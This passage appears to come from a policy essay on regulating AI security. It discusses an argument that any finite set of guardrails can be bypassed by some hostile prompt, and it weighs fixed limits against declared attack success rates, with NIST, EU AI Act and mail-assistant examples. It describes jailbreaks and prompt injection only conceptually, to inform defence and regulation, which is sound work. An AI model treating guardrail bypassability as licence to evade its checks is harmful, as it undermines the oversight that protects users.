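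A mathematical argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) bears on part of this dispute. It applies Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to an AI system's guardrails, the rules and checks that decide what the system may do. In the form Vassilev uses, the theorem implies that for any checker, there is some truth it can't establish. He treats a finite set of guardrails as such a checker and concludes that some hostile prompt will always get past it. A developer can add a rule against that prompt, but the enlarged set is also finite, so the argument applies again.

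The result counts against any clause that demands complete resistance to hostile prompts. It doesn't show how rare successful prompts are or how much effort it takes to find one, so a clause could still set a limit on either. The result is least relevant to controls that don't have to judge a prompt, such as a fixed limit on the number of recipients.

NIST concludes that developers should keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their defences, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. A tester could estimate those resources, for example in hours of expert work, as the UK AI Security Institute does for jailbreaks. But the estimate depends on the experts and their tools, and an automated attacker that needs fewer resources can make it obsolete.

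A standard can keep its numbers current by specifying the test method and leaving the limits to a separate schedule that is revised every few months. Another option is to require each company to declare its own figure and meet it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act already requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The Act has no equivalent rule for attack success rates. If it did, a regulator could repeat the test with fresh attacks and penalise a company whose declared rate was far too low. If every company used the same method, buyers could compare their figures, and nobody would have to agree on one pass mark for a film recommender and a recruitment tool.

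Fixed limits make most sense for the parts of a system that don't depend on a model's judgement. A standard could require the mail assistant to log every outgoing message and never send a file to a new address without a check outside the model. Those limits won't become obsolete when someone writes a better prompt injection. For the model's own resistance to attack, requiring companies to measure it regularly and declare the results seems more honest than setting a permanent threshold, though it gives regulators a weaker case against a company that declares a poor result and sells the product anyway.
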